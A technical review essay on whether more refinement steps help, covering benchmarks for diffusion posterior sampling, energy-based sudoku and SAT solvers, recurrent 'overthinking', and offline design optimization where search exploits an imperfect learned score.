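To sample from a posterior, the method must also follow the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$, where $y$ is a measurement of the clean signal. This likelihood averages over every clean signal that could have produced $x_t$ and is usually impossible to compute. One popular method, diffusion posterior sampling, treats the denoiser's average as if it were the clean signal.

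To see the effect with one unknown, suppose $x_0$ has a normal prior with variance 1, $\alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$, and the measurement $y$ adds noise of variance $s^2$. Given $x_t$, the clean value has mean $\alpha x_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so $y$ has variance $\sigma^2+s^2$. The approximation uses only $s^2$, which makes the pull toward the measurement too strong by a factor of $(\sigma^2+s^2)/s^2$. This factor is 51 when $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $s^2=0.01$, and it shrinks to 1 as $\sigma^2$ goes to 0. In practice, users multiply the pull by a tuned weight, but a constant weight can't be right at every noise level.

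### A benchmark with an exact denoiser

In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) tested such methods on signals with a known distribution. Each signal has 64 values, and each value is the previous one plus an independent random jump. The jumps follow one of six distributions: normal, Laplace, a mixture of exact zeros and Laplace jumps, or Student's t with one, two or three degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, very large jumps are fairly common.

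The sampler has to recover a signal from one of four kinds of noisy measurement:

- the signal itself (denoising);
- a blurred version of it (deconvolution);
- about 40% of its values (imputation);
- its lowest frequencies plus about 40% of the others (partial Fourier measurements, which resemble those in medical scanners).

For the reference posterior, Zach and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that repeatedly redraws one group of variables from its exact distribution given the rest. Auxiliary variables make each of those distributions easy to sample here. They discarded the first 100,000 iterations for each measurement and kept 200,000 draws.

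The same Gibbs method can also serve as an "oracle" denoiser. At each of the 1,000 diffusion steps, a short Gibbs run samples clean signals that could have produced the current noisy one, and these samples replace the learned network's output. This removes the error in the learned score, except for a little sampling noise, but leaves the errors from the rest of the diffusion algorithm.

They tested three algorithms. C-DPS treats the denoised average as the clean signal. DiffPIR adjusts the denoised average to fit the measurement at each step before adding noise again. DPnP alternates between drawing a clean signal and drawing one that agrees with the measurement.

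One score compares the squared error of a method's average draw with that of the exact posterior mean, in decibels. A score of 0 means equal error, 3 means about twice the error, and 10 means ten times the error. The other score is coverage. For each measurement, Zach and colleagues ranked a method's draws by their true posterior density and set a threshold that 90% of the draws exceed. The true signal's density should exceed that threshold for 90% of measurements. With the Gibbs draws, it did so for between 86% and 92%, depending on the task.

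The deconvolution results with the learned denoiser show how far the two scores can diverge.

| Jumps | C-DPS: excess error, coverage | DiffPIR: excess error, coverage | DPnP: excess error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.12 dB, 0.00 | 0.07 dB, 0.00 | 0.10 dB, 0.12 |
| Laplace | 0.12 dB, 0.01 | 0.07 dB, 0.00 | 0.13 dB, 0.06 |
| Zeros and Laplace | 4.30 dB, 1.00 | 1.09 dB, 1.00 | 1.71 dB, 1.00 |
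| Student's t, one degree of freedom | 18.30 dB, 1.00 | 10.45 dB, 0.97 | 7.84 dB, 0.50 |

With normal jumps, the averages are about as good as the mean of 50 draws can be, since even exact posterior draws would have an excess of roughly 0.09 dB. But coverage is between 0 and 0.12, because the draws cluster too tightly around the most probable signals. No algorithm was well calibrated overall on the other problems either, though DPnP usually came closest.

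Coverage of 0.00 may reflect only small errors in spread, which add up across 64 unknowns. If the draws had the right mean and a normal shape but standard deviations 20% too small in every direction, coverage would be about 0.11. If they were 30% too small, it would be below 0.01.

Coverage of 1.00 is also a poor result, because it means only that the true signal nearly always has a higher density than the method's least likely draws, which would be true even if the draws were absurd. For the jumps that include exact zeros, a likely explanation is that true signals contain perfectly flat stretches, which a neural denoiser reproduces only approximately. With the oracle denoiser, DPnP's coverage on this task fell from 1.00 to 0.31, which fits that explanation but is still far from 0.90.

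Heavy-tailed jumps also made the averages less accurate. With one degree of freedom, C-DPS had about 68 times the squared error of the exact posterior mean. A much simpler method, which penalizes the total size of the jumps, had about 1.5 times that of the exact posterior mean (an excess of 1.87 dB) and beat all three diffusion algorithms.

### When a better denoiser makes the answer worse

For normal and Laplace jumps, replacing the learned denoiser with the oracle changed the excess error by at most 0.04 dB on any of the four problems and hardly changed coverage on deconvolution. The wrong spread on these signals therefore came mainly from the algorithms or their settings, not the learned denoiser.

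On deconvolution of heavy-tailed signals with one degree of freedom, replacing the learned denoiser with the oracle improved DPnP by 5.0 dB but made C-DPS 6.6 dB worse and DiffPIR 13.6 dB worse. Zach and colleagues had tuned every algorithm with the learned denoiser and kept those settings for the oracle. Those settings probably compensated for the learned denoiser's errors. After brief tuning by hand, DiffPIR did much better with the oracle than with the learned denoiser, so an experimenter who swaps in an exact component without retuning can easily misidentify the source of the error.

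The tuning may also explain some of the missing spread. Zach and colleagues chose settings that minimized the squared error of an average of ten draws. If $V$ is the expected squared error of the exact posterior mean, an average of $n$ exact posterior draws has an expected error of

$$V\left(1+\tfrac1n\right).$$

A perfect sampler therefore has an error of $1.1V$ in the tuning test, while a sampler that returns the posterior mean ten times has an error of $V$. The criterion favours draws that are too close together. Tuning for coverage might have given better-calibrated results, perhaps with slightly less accurate averages.

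Zach and colleagues scored only the final draws and used 1,000 diffusion steps throughout, so their experiments do not show whether 2,000 steps would have helped. For normal priors, they cite earlier theoretical work that gives the distance between the correct distribution and the sampler's distribution at intermediate noise levels. That theory covers only some algorithms, and it does not cover the signals on which the samplers failed most badly.

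### Physical fields

Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, moved from 64 values to fields of up to 128 × 128. Their four tasks are physical problems in which many fields fit the same observations:

- **Darcy flow:** infer which parts of a porous material let fluid through easily, from 128 pressure sensors.
- **Poisson source recovery:** infer a smooth source field from 128 readings of the potential it creates.
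- **Carbon storage:** infer the permeability of underground rock from carbon dioxide levels at two wells, which cover 1% of the grid.
- **Light transport:** infer the structure of two cloudy layers from a coarse optical image.

Yao and colleagues built reference posteriors by sampling large pools of fields from the prior and keeping those that roughly matched the observations, giving closer matches more weight. For carbon storage, the pool had two million fields, and a neural network replaced the slow simulator. Eight solvers then produced sets of fields for the same observations, and the researchers compared each set's mean, standard deviation and overall distribution with the reference.

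In every task, the solver with the most accurate mean also had the most accurate standard deviation.

| Task | Best solver | Relative error of the mean | Relative error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | DDIS | 6% | 41% |
| Poisson source | DDIS | 14% | 31% |
| Carbon storage | FunDPS | 14% | 30% |
| Light transport | ES-MDA | 13% | 20% |

DDIS and FunDPS are diffusion samplers that treat the unknown as a continuous field. ES-MDA is a classical method that repeatedly adjusts a set of guesses to fit the data. Even the best solvers estimated the spread much less accurately than the mean.

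A solver can estimate the posterior mean well and its spread badly. On light transport, Yao and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a fast network repeatedly, in a single pass each time, with random units switched off. Its mean was slightly more accurate than that of FunDPS (15.5% error against 16.1%), but its fields looked too smooth and its standard deviation was off by 85%, compared with 29% for FunDPS. A solver whose samples were all identical would have an error of 100%. Dropout took about six seconds and FunDPS more than five minutes, so the extra computation came with a much more accurate spread but no improvement in the mean. However, the two solvers differ in much more than the number of steps, so this comparison doesn't show that iteration alone produced the gain.

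Comparing samples with a single true field can be misleading. By the formula above, the expected squared error is $2V$ for one exact posterior draw but only $V$ for the posterior mean. A solver can therefore improve its score by discarding real uncertainty. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained one solver's prior on a wider range of Poisson sources. The error against a single reference field fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the error in the standard deviation rose from 0.32 to 0.37. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions, rose from 0.27 to 0.37.

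The reference posteriors may also be inaccurate. Yao and colleagues scored the same solver outputs against two independent sets of reference samples, and the scores differed by less than 8%, except on a measure of fine texture. This check can detect sampling error, but not a mistake that both sets share. The weights may contain such a mistake. The formulas in the appendix average the squared mismatch over the sensors, whereas the likelihood for independent noise sums it. With 128 readings, averaging corresponds to noise about 11 times as large as stated. For carbon storage, the noise level would be 0.45 instead of 0.04, on a saturation scale from 0 to 1. The references may therefore be wider than the posteriors for the stated noise, which may account for some of the solvers' apparent overconfidence.

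### Guidance that fits the data too well

Of these diffusion studies, an experiment with FunDPS on Poisson source recovery comes closest to providing a true-versus-proxy curve. Yao and colleagues varied the guidance weight, which sets how strongly each step pulls the sample toward the observations, from 0 to 1,000. In theory, the right weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance, and the best weight did generally rise as the assumed noise fell.

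Stronger guidance made the samples fit the observations better. When guidance was very weak, the data had too little influence on the samples, so strengthening the guidance also brought them closer to the reference posterior. Beyond some guidance weight, the samples continued to fit the observations better but moved away from the reference posterior, often because they became too similar to one another.

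The best guidance weight also depended on the measure, and no single weight in the sweep was best for both the mean and the standard deviation. The standard deviation was often most accurate at a much lower weight than the mean, so tuning guidance for an accurate mean will tend to give too little spread.

These curves have a turning point as the strength of guidance varies, with the number of steps fixed at 500. To measure the effect of the number of steps, an experimenter would have to repeat the complete run with, say, 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 steps, retune the guidance for each, and compare each final set of samples with the reference posterior. Stopping a single diffusion run halfway would not work, because it would produce a noisy field rather than an earlier answer.

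## Do more steps on a learned energy solve more puzzles?

A sudoku has one correct answer, so a refinement method doesn't need to estimate a distribution over answers. It either reaches the solution or it doesn't, so the effect of extra steps is easy to measure.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check a completed sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes. It can check a proposed matrix inverse by multiplying it by the original matrix, a solution to a logical formula by substituting in the true and false values, and a path through a maze by comparing its length with the shortest that an exhaustive search finds. The experimenter can also make each problem harder by using fewer given digits, larger mazes and graphs, longer formulas, or matrices that are closer to having no inverse.

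The Maze-Hard benchmark compares each answer with a single stored shortest path, although many of its 30 × 30 mazes have several. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (*Energy-Based Reasoners*, 2026) scored the same outputs against the stored path and against the shortest possible length. They found that 87.4% matched the stored path, while 94.1% were shortest paths.

Logical formulas also show why a learned score might be easier to obtain than a learned solver. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and a solution makes at least one of the three true in every clause. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that counting the violated clauses is quick, whereas solving the formula takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard assumption. A network that outputs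 solutions in one pass would therefore have to grow exponentially with the problem, while one that only scores candidates could stay small. However, searching for a low score is still hard, and the argument does not guarantee that gradient steps will find one or that training will produce a correct score.

### Descent on an energy

In these methods, a network computes an energy $E(x,y)$ for a problem $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, and training aims to make the energy lowest at the correct answer. To solve a new problem, the method starts from a random $y$ and repeats

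$$y\leftarrow y-\lambda\,\nabla_y E(x,y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_y E$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. For a sudoku, $y$ can hold nine numbers per cell, one for each digit, and the digit with the largest number becomes the cell's final answer.

Inverting a single number $a$ shows why harder problems can need more steps. The energy $(ay-1)^2$ is zero at the correct answer, $y=1/a$. With a step size of $\lambda=0.25$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-a^2/2$. If $a=1$, ten steps cut the error about a thousandfold. If $a=0.2$, the same reduction takes 342 steps. A matrix that is close to having no inverse has directions that behave like a small $a$. Because this energy is exact, taking more steps keeps reducing the error.

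### IREM and IRED

Du, Li and colleagues train their method, IREM, by starting from noise, taking five descent steps, and adjusting the network to reduce the squared distance between the result and the correct answer. Five steps may end well short of the energy's minimum, so taking more steps at test time can move a good answer past the correct one. This happened in the Gaussian example with c = 3, where the answer was best at step 5.

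To prevent this, Du and colleagues stored the end points of earlier descents and started some of the training runs from them, so the network also trained on states reached after many steps. On the task of finding the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a graph, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.049 to 0.029.

The models were trained on graphs of up to ten nodes and tested on graphs of 15. IREM's error on the larger graphs was 0.046, compared with 0.108 for a recurrent network and 1.41 for a network that answers in one pass. IREM's error kept falling when it ran for more than the five steps used in training, and it improved most on the harder problems. It did poorly when answers had discrete values, as in sudoku.

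*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) addressed this weakness with a method called IRED, which learns ten energies, from very smooth to very sharp. It trains each one by adding noise to a correct answer and fitting the energy's gradient to that noise, so that a downhill step removes some of the noise. A second loss penalizes the network when a corrupted answer gets a lower energy than the correct one. At test time, IRED takes several steps on each energy in turn and rejects any step that would raise the energy.

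IRED was trained on sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits and tested on similar puzzles and on harder ones with 17 to 34.

| Method | Similar puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent relational network, no energy | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED without the second loss, one step per energy | 98.8% | 45.1% |
| IRED without the second loss, several steps per energy | 99.3% | 59.7% |
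| IRED, complete | 99.4% | 62.1% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of extra steps. They raised the solve rate by 14.6 percentage points on the harder puzzles but by only half a point on the similar ones, where there was little room for improvement.

The gain was much smaller on matrix inversion. Going from 10 to 40 steps lowered the error on harder matrices by only about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063, though the paper calls this a substantial improvement. The remaining error is more than 20 times the error on ordinary matrices.

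Du and colleagues found that IRED failed on some sudoku puzzles because its learned energy was lower for a board that broke the rules than for the true solution. More steps cannot fix these failures. Du and colleagues do not report how many of the unsolved puzzles failed for this reason.

### Adding up small energies

Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, learned an energy for a single clause and added up copies of it to score a whole 3-SAT formula. The sum has many false minima, so they ran many candidates in parallel and repeatedly replaced high-energy candidates with copies of low-energy ones.

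Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024 raised the number of formulas solved from 30 to 91 in a set of 100 with 20 variables and 91 clauses each. On formulas with 50 variables and 218 clauses, the same increase raised the number solved from 2 to 43. Improving the energy also helped. Without additional training on complete formulas, the summed energy solved only 57 of the 20-variable formulas.

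One network in the comparison satisfied 96% of the clauses but solved only 5 of the 100 formulas. Each formula has 91 clauses, so satisfying 96% typically leaves three or four violated. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of clauses on average.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

Energy-Based Reasoners (EBRs) apply gradient descent to a hidden state, with one vector per cell, instead of to the answer itself. A small transformer computes the energy of this state for the given puzzle, and a linear layer reads the answer from the state. One iteration is 21 gradient steps with some added noise. After each step, the method rescales the vectors to a fixed length so they don't grow without limit.

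During training on sudokus, a run lasts at most four iterations, each starting where the previous one ended. The main loss compares the answers read from the last seven states of each iteration with the solution. A convergence loss penalizes runs that settle on a wrong answer or keep moving after reaching the right one. The step size and the number of steps vary randomly, so the network can't rely on one schedule.

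Chen and colleagues tested the method on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. They made 1,000 transformed versions of each training puzzle. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are correct.

The natural comparison is with networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state but have no energy. Two of these, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), always produce the same answer to a given puzzle. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a random alternative called GRAM, which adds a random vector to the state at each transition. The network sets the mean and variance of that vector. In training, a second network that is given the solution produces helpful random vectors, and the first learns to produce similar ones without it. Separate runs can then follow different paths,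 and GRAM returns the most common answer.

| Share of Sudoku-Extreme solved | 8 iterations | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 50.4% | 56.8% | 60.2% | – |
| TRM | 79.3% | 83.6% | 86.6% | – |
| GRAM, one run | 80.2% | 86.6% | 90.7% | – |
| GRAM, most common of 20 answers | 94.1% | 96.1% | 96.9% | – |
| EBR, one run | 92.0% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| EBR, lowest energy of five runs | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

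Each doubling of the iterations cut a single EBR run's failures by more than half, from 8.0% at eight iterations to 0.6% at 64. GRAM's failures fell by only about a third per doubling. Failures did not start rising again even at 16 times the number of iterations used in training. With about the same computation, EBR's 64 iterations solved 99.4% of puzzles, while TRM's 32 solved 86.6%.

Most puzzles needed far fewer than 64 iterations. When Chen and colleagues stopped each run once the gradient became small, the average fell to 5.6 iterations and accuracy stayed at 99.4%. So the later iterations help only a small group of difficult puzzles.

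### Energy as a judge of finished answers

Choosing among the five runs uses the energy differently, as a score for finished answers. This works better than one would expect from the losses, since neither directly compares the energies of right and wrong answers. Solved runs still ended at lower energy than failed ones. Choosing the run with the lowest energy beat choosing the one that had settled most completely, and it came close to an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever one exists. With five runs, choosing by energy was wrong on only 0.1% of puzzles, so even the oracle could gain no more than that.

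A larger pool of runs could still reveal errors. Chen and colleagues used at most eight runs, which left 0.08% of the puzzles unsolved. If wrong boards with lower energy than the solution are spread evenly over the puzzles, they appear in at most about one run in 10,000. Eight runs would rarely include such a board, but a search over many thousands might.

An early version of the energy favoured wrong answers on mazes. The total energy was a sum of terms that could be negative, and cells on the path received negative terms, so a long detour had lower energy than the shortest path. Chen and colleagues could recognize the fault because they knew the true shortest length. Once they understood why it happened, they fixed it by forcing every term to be non-negative. Even with the fix, choosing the lowest-energy result of five runs raised the share of shortest paths only from 94.1% to 94.8%.

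Some sudoku runs also settled in a false minimum, where the gradient is small but the answer is wrong. More often, failed runs ended with large gradients and relatively high energy. These failures look like optimizer error, since the energy is correctly high for a poor state but descent has not found a better one. IRED's rule-breaking boards with very low energy were objective error. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can compare the energy of the failed answer with that of the known solution. EBR's energy applies to hidden states, so the end point of a successful run on the same puzzle could replace the known solution in this comparison.

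### Is the energy responsible?

To test the role of the energy, Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a network that outputs the next state directly. Single-run accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. However, they trained each variant only once, and the version without an energy kept settings designed for energy descent. Other networks without an energy do much better when their designers tune them for that purpose. TRM's own paper reports 87.4%, and a method called Looped Flows reaches 97.9%.

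Removing the convergence loss while keeping the energy lowered accuracy even more, to 45.32%. Replacing that loss with a separately trained stopping signal brought accuracy back up to 92.42%. An explicit energy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy on these puzzles.

How training handles alternative solutions can matter as much. The 8 × 8 queens puzzle requires placing eight queens so that none attacks another, and a partly filled board often has several solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained toward one stored solution, accuracy was 65.4%. Running two trajectories and training on the better one raised it to 72.2%, and also comparing that trajectory with the nearest valid solution raised it to 100%. On 10 × 10 boards, 20 runs found 92.0% of the distinct solutions, against 57.5% for GRAM. This measure does not show whether the solutions appear in the right proportions,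 which sampling from a posterior would require.

### A failure with falling energy

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a similar system that failed. An encoder turns a logical formula into a vector, and a decoder turns that vector into true or false values for five variables. Answers decoded directly from the encoder's vector scored about 95%. The full system adjusts a series of eight vectors to lower a learned energy, then decodes the eighth. The energy fell steadily on every formula plotted, but the answers scored only about 56%.

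Johansson mainly blames a mismatch between the two stages, since the decoder was trained only on the encoder's vectors and descent moves the vectors into regions outside its training data. This is plausible, but the score may have been low before descent began. Only the first of the eight vectors starts at the encoded formula. The decoder reads the eighth, which starts as a small amount of random noise with no information about the formula.

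The plots do not settle this question. One shows the score staying flat for 200 steps while the energy falls, as we would expect if the score was low from the start. Another is supposed to show the score falling from a high value at step 1. But Johansson attributes this high value to the first vector being equal to the encoded formula, so the horizontal axis may show position in the series of eight vectors instead of descent steps. Decoding the eighth vector before the first descent step would show how much of the drop comes from descent.

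The 56% score is also implausible under Johansson's definition, the share of satisfied clauses. A random assignment violates a three-part clause only if all three parts are false, so guessing satisfies seven clauses in eight on average, and a decoder that reads noise has no reason to do far worse. If the score is actually the share of formulas solved completely, guessing would give roughly 45% for formulas with three to ten clauses, and 56% would be slightly better. The results on a shortest-path task raise the same doubt. Johansson reports 0–3% accuracy per node, but marking every node as off the path would usually get more than half of them right.

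The energy was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Johansson trained it to be lower for reference series of vectors than for disturbed ones, without using the correctness of the decoded answer. Its correlation with the score was weak on logic problems, and its correlation with the size of the error on arithmetic problems was 0.07. The energy fell without the answers improving, but the experiment does not show that descent made them worse. Johansson designed further tests of the starting point, the number of steps and the decoder's training, but leaves their results to a later version.

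### Overthinking without an objective

Accuracy can also fall with more steps when there is no energy to exploit, but more steps helped in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021). The study trained networks that apply the same layers repeatedly on easy problems, then tested them on harder problems with more iterations. In one task, prefix sums, the network must output, for every position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Networks trained on 32 bits got over 90% of somewhat longer strings right when they ran for longer. On mazes, networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of a larger size, and five more iterations raised this to about 70%.

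Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, which can hide a decline in accuracy at later iterations. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) reported such a decline in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and called it overthinking. On chess puzzles, the accuracy of the older networks fell sharply after about 70 iterations. These networks were not optimizing a proxy, so the decline cannot come from exploiting a proxy's flaws. More likely, small errors accumulate until the state no longer resembles anything in training. If accuracy under a learned energy rises and then falls with more steps, the cause could be the same, so the fall alone does not prove that the energy is wrong.

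Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They fed the original problem back into the network at every iteration so that it stayed available throughout. During training, they also ran the network for a random number of iterations and then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, while the older networks solved none. Networks whose training always began from the first iteration solved 90%. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes with both changes and 83% with only the first, but failed without the first change.

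Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect of feeding the problem back to the network. They ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. The improved network still solved the maze in its input. Without access to the original problem, a network can only continue with the maze encoded in its state.

### False fixed points

Stability is useful only if the state settles on the right answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM could solve very hard sudokus yet fail on one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Its training puzzles were all extremely hard, so it rarely trained on boards that were almost finished. When Ren and Liu added easier versions of the training puzzles, with some blanks filled in, these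 failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

They also found that the error on a single puzzle usually stays on a plateau for many iterations and then drops suddenly to zero, or never does. The average over puzzles is misleading because it declines smoothly with each iteration. During the plateau, the state often sits near a false fixed point, a state that gives a wrong answer but that the network's updates lead back to.

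In one example, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes along a line from a false fixed point to the true one. The count rose slightly, then fell to zero, so the false point was a local minimum of the count. Ren and Liu warn that HRM may not be minimizing anything like this count. But the example shows that even with an energy that is zero only for a valid board, a method that moves only downhill could get stuck at the same false point.

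Trying new starting points helps. Ren and Liu ran the network on nine copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when they also used the easier training puzzles and ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, which implies roughly 90 runs per puzzle. Voting works well on sudokus because correct runs all give the same board, while wrong runs can give many different ones.

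### What the successes have in common

Several of the successful methods train on states that their own refinement reaches. IREM restarts from stored end points, EBR continues from its previous iteration, and Bansal and colleagues start from random intermediate states. In direct comparisons for IREM and for Bansal and colleagues' method, this kind of training reduced the error considerably. Johansson's decoder did not have such training and learned only from the encoder's output.

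IRED succeeds in another way. On sudokus, it trains on correct answers with various amounts of noise and still gains a lot from extra steps. The noisy answers may cover enough of the states that descent visits, and rejecting steps that raise the energy may keep runs from drifting away. The correct answer also directly shapes the gradient in IRED, as it does in IREM and EBR but did not in Johansson's energy. No experiment has varied these two factors separately within one system, so their relative importance is unclear.

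IRED's test puzzles also differ more from its training puzzles than EBR's do. EBR's 99.4% comes from puzzles of the same kind as those in training, and the extra iterations tested whether descent remains stable. IRED's 62.1% comes from puzzles with fewer given digits than most of those in training, so it also tests whether the energy remains correct on unfamiliar problems. An energy that passes the first test could still fail the second. Running EBR on a harder set and comparing the energies of its failed and successful runs would show whether unstable descent or an incorrect energy causes errors first. For puzzles, this comparison needs only a program that checks the answers, whereas checking a learned score for designs may need a costly measurement of every candidate.

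## What happens when a search climbs a learned score for designs?

To learn how good a new protein or alloy is, someone has to make it and measure it. Offline model-based optimization tries to improve designs without new measurements. It takes a fixed list of past designs $x$ with measured scores $y$, fits a model $\hat f$ that predicts the score of any design, and searches for a design with a high predicted score. The simplest search is gradient ascent,

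$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla\hat f(x_t),$$

which starts from a good past design and changes it a little at each step, with $\eta$ setting the step size.

### Why the steps leave the data

Suppose a design is a single number $x$ with true score $1-(x-1)^2$, so the best design is $x=1$. The past designs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the model is a straight line. The best-fitting line is $\hat f(x)=1.5x+0.04$, which is within about 0.04 of the true score on every past design. Ascent with $\eta=0.1$ starts from the best past design, $x=0.5$.

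| Step | Design x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 2.37 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 8.00 | 12.04 | −48.00 |

The true score peaks at step 3, and by step 7 the design is worse than the one the search started from. Neural networks can fit curves that a straight line can't, but their predictions outside the training data are also guesses.

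Real designs can go wrong in many more directions. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) drew 3,200 random designs for several tasks in *Design-Bench*, their collection of test problems for this field. These designs generally scored below the best past design. Good designs seem to fill only a thin region of the space. Ascent is worse than a random walk in one respect, because it goes wherever the prediction rises, and outside the data the prediction often rises because it is too high. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, calls the result objective hacking, or reward hacking.

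Staying close to past designs would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most improvements. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues explain why a search might find a better design than any in its data. If the score is a sum of separate parts, and different past designs have the best version of different parts, a model that learns the parts can combine the best versions into a design that nobody has tried.

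### A penalty on what the search finds

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) published early evidence that the true score rises and then falls during the search, in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They fitted an ordinary neural network to past designs, ran gradient ascent on its predicted score, and plotted the true score after each step. The true score was good at a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse with more.

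Their remedy, conservative objective models (COMs), changes how the model is trained. The training loss is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the usual squared error on the past designs $D$. The first term is the average prediction on $\mu$, the designs that 50 steps of ascent on the current model reach from past designs. Minimizing it lowers the predicted scores of the designs the search currently finds. This alone could also lower the predictions for past designs, so the middle term raises those again. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much these two terms count relative to the squared error. Training alternates between running the ascent and updating the model, so the penalty keeps applying to the designs the search reaches as the model changes. Several of the energy-based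 puzzle solvers also trained on states that their own refinement reached.

The one-number example shows what $\alpha$ does. With $\alpha=0.1$, the slope of the line falls from 1.5 to 0.06, and 50 steps take the design from 0.5 only to 0.8, where the true score is 0.96. With $\alpha=0.01$, the search still overshoots to 2.7 and a true score of −1.9. With $\alpha=1$, it barely moves and ends at 0.78. Even the good setting only postpones the turning point, from step 3 to step 83. (A network can do better than a line here, because it can place a peak near the data.)

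Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness and an idealized network, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the average prediction on the designs found by the search from exceeding their average true score. The proof covers only as many search steps as training used, so they also stop the final search at 50 steps. In practice, they adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the average prediction on $\mu$ from exceeding the average on $D$ by more than a fixed amount. Increasing this amount made the search more stable within the range they tried, even though the formula makes it a weaker restriction.

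The true scores of the conservative model's designs stayed high over many steps on the plotted tasks. The final scores are more mixed. Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and the scores below are normalized within each task.

| Task | Best past design | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
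| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Ant robot body | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

On the Ant task, plain ascent started from the 128 best past designs and made them so much worse that even the best result was far below the best starting point. COMs prevented most of that damage. But on the DNA and superconductor tasks, where plain ascent worked, the typical COMs design was worse than the typical plain ascent design, because the COMs penalty lowers predictions for good new designs along with bad ones.

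The comparison also favours COMs in the number of search steps. COMs ran for 50 steps, while the figures for plain ascent match those in *Design-Bench*, where the search ran for 200. The extra 150 steps may explain some of the gap on the robot tasks, so the step-by-step plot is better evidence than the table.

In the Hopper row, the result depends heavily on the choice of summary. Researchers usually report the best of 128 designs, and by that measure plain ascent slightly improved on the data, but its median design scored 0.09. Someone who can build and test all 128 designs gets the best score, but with only one build the score would probably be closer to the median.

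### Stability as a measured quantity

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, penalize a different symptom, the model's sensitivity to small random changes in its weights. They measure sensitivity as the probability that such changes shift the model's average prediction on the past designs by more than a set amount, and they add this probability to the training loss. They then varied the number of ascent steps for plain ascent and for COMs, on the superconductor task and the eight-letter DNA task. With few steps, both methods did better without the penalty than with it, but this reversed as the number of steps increased.

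The penalty raised the final score in most of 66 combinations of method and task, by an average of about two points on a 100-point scale. In the worst case, plain ascent on the Ant body, the score rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, still far below the 0.57 of the best past design. This may be because the penalty measures the model's sensitivity on past designs, and a model that is steady there can still be erratic on the designs the search reaches.

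Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SOO-Bench*, turned stability across steps into a number. If $f(x_t)$ is the true score at step $t$ of $T$, and $f(x_{\text{off}})$ is the score of the best past design, they define

$$\mathrm{OI}=\frac{\sum_t f(x_t)}{T\,f(x_{\text{off}})},\qquad \mathrm{SI}=\frac{\sum_t f(x_t)}{T\,\max_t f(x_t)},\qquad \mathrm{SO}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{OI}\cdot\mathrm{SI}}{\mathrm{OI}+\mathrm{SI}}.$$

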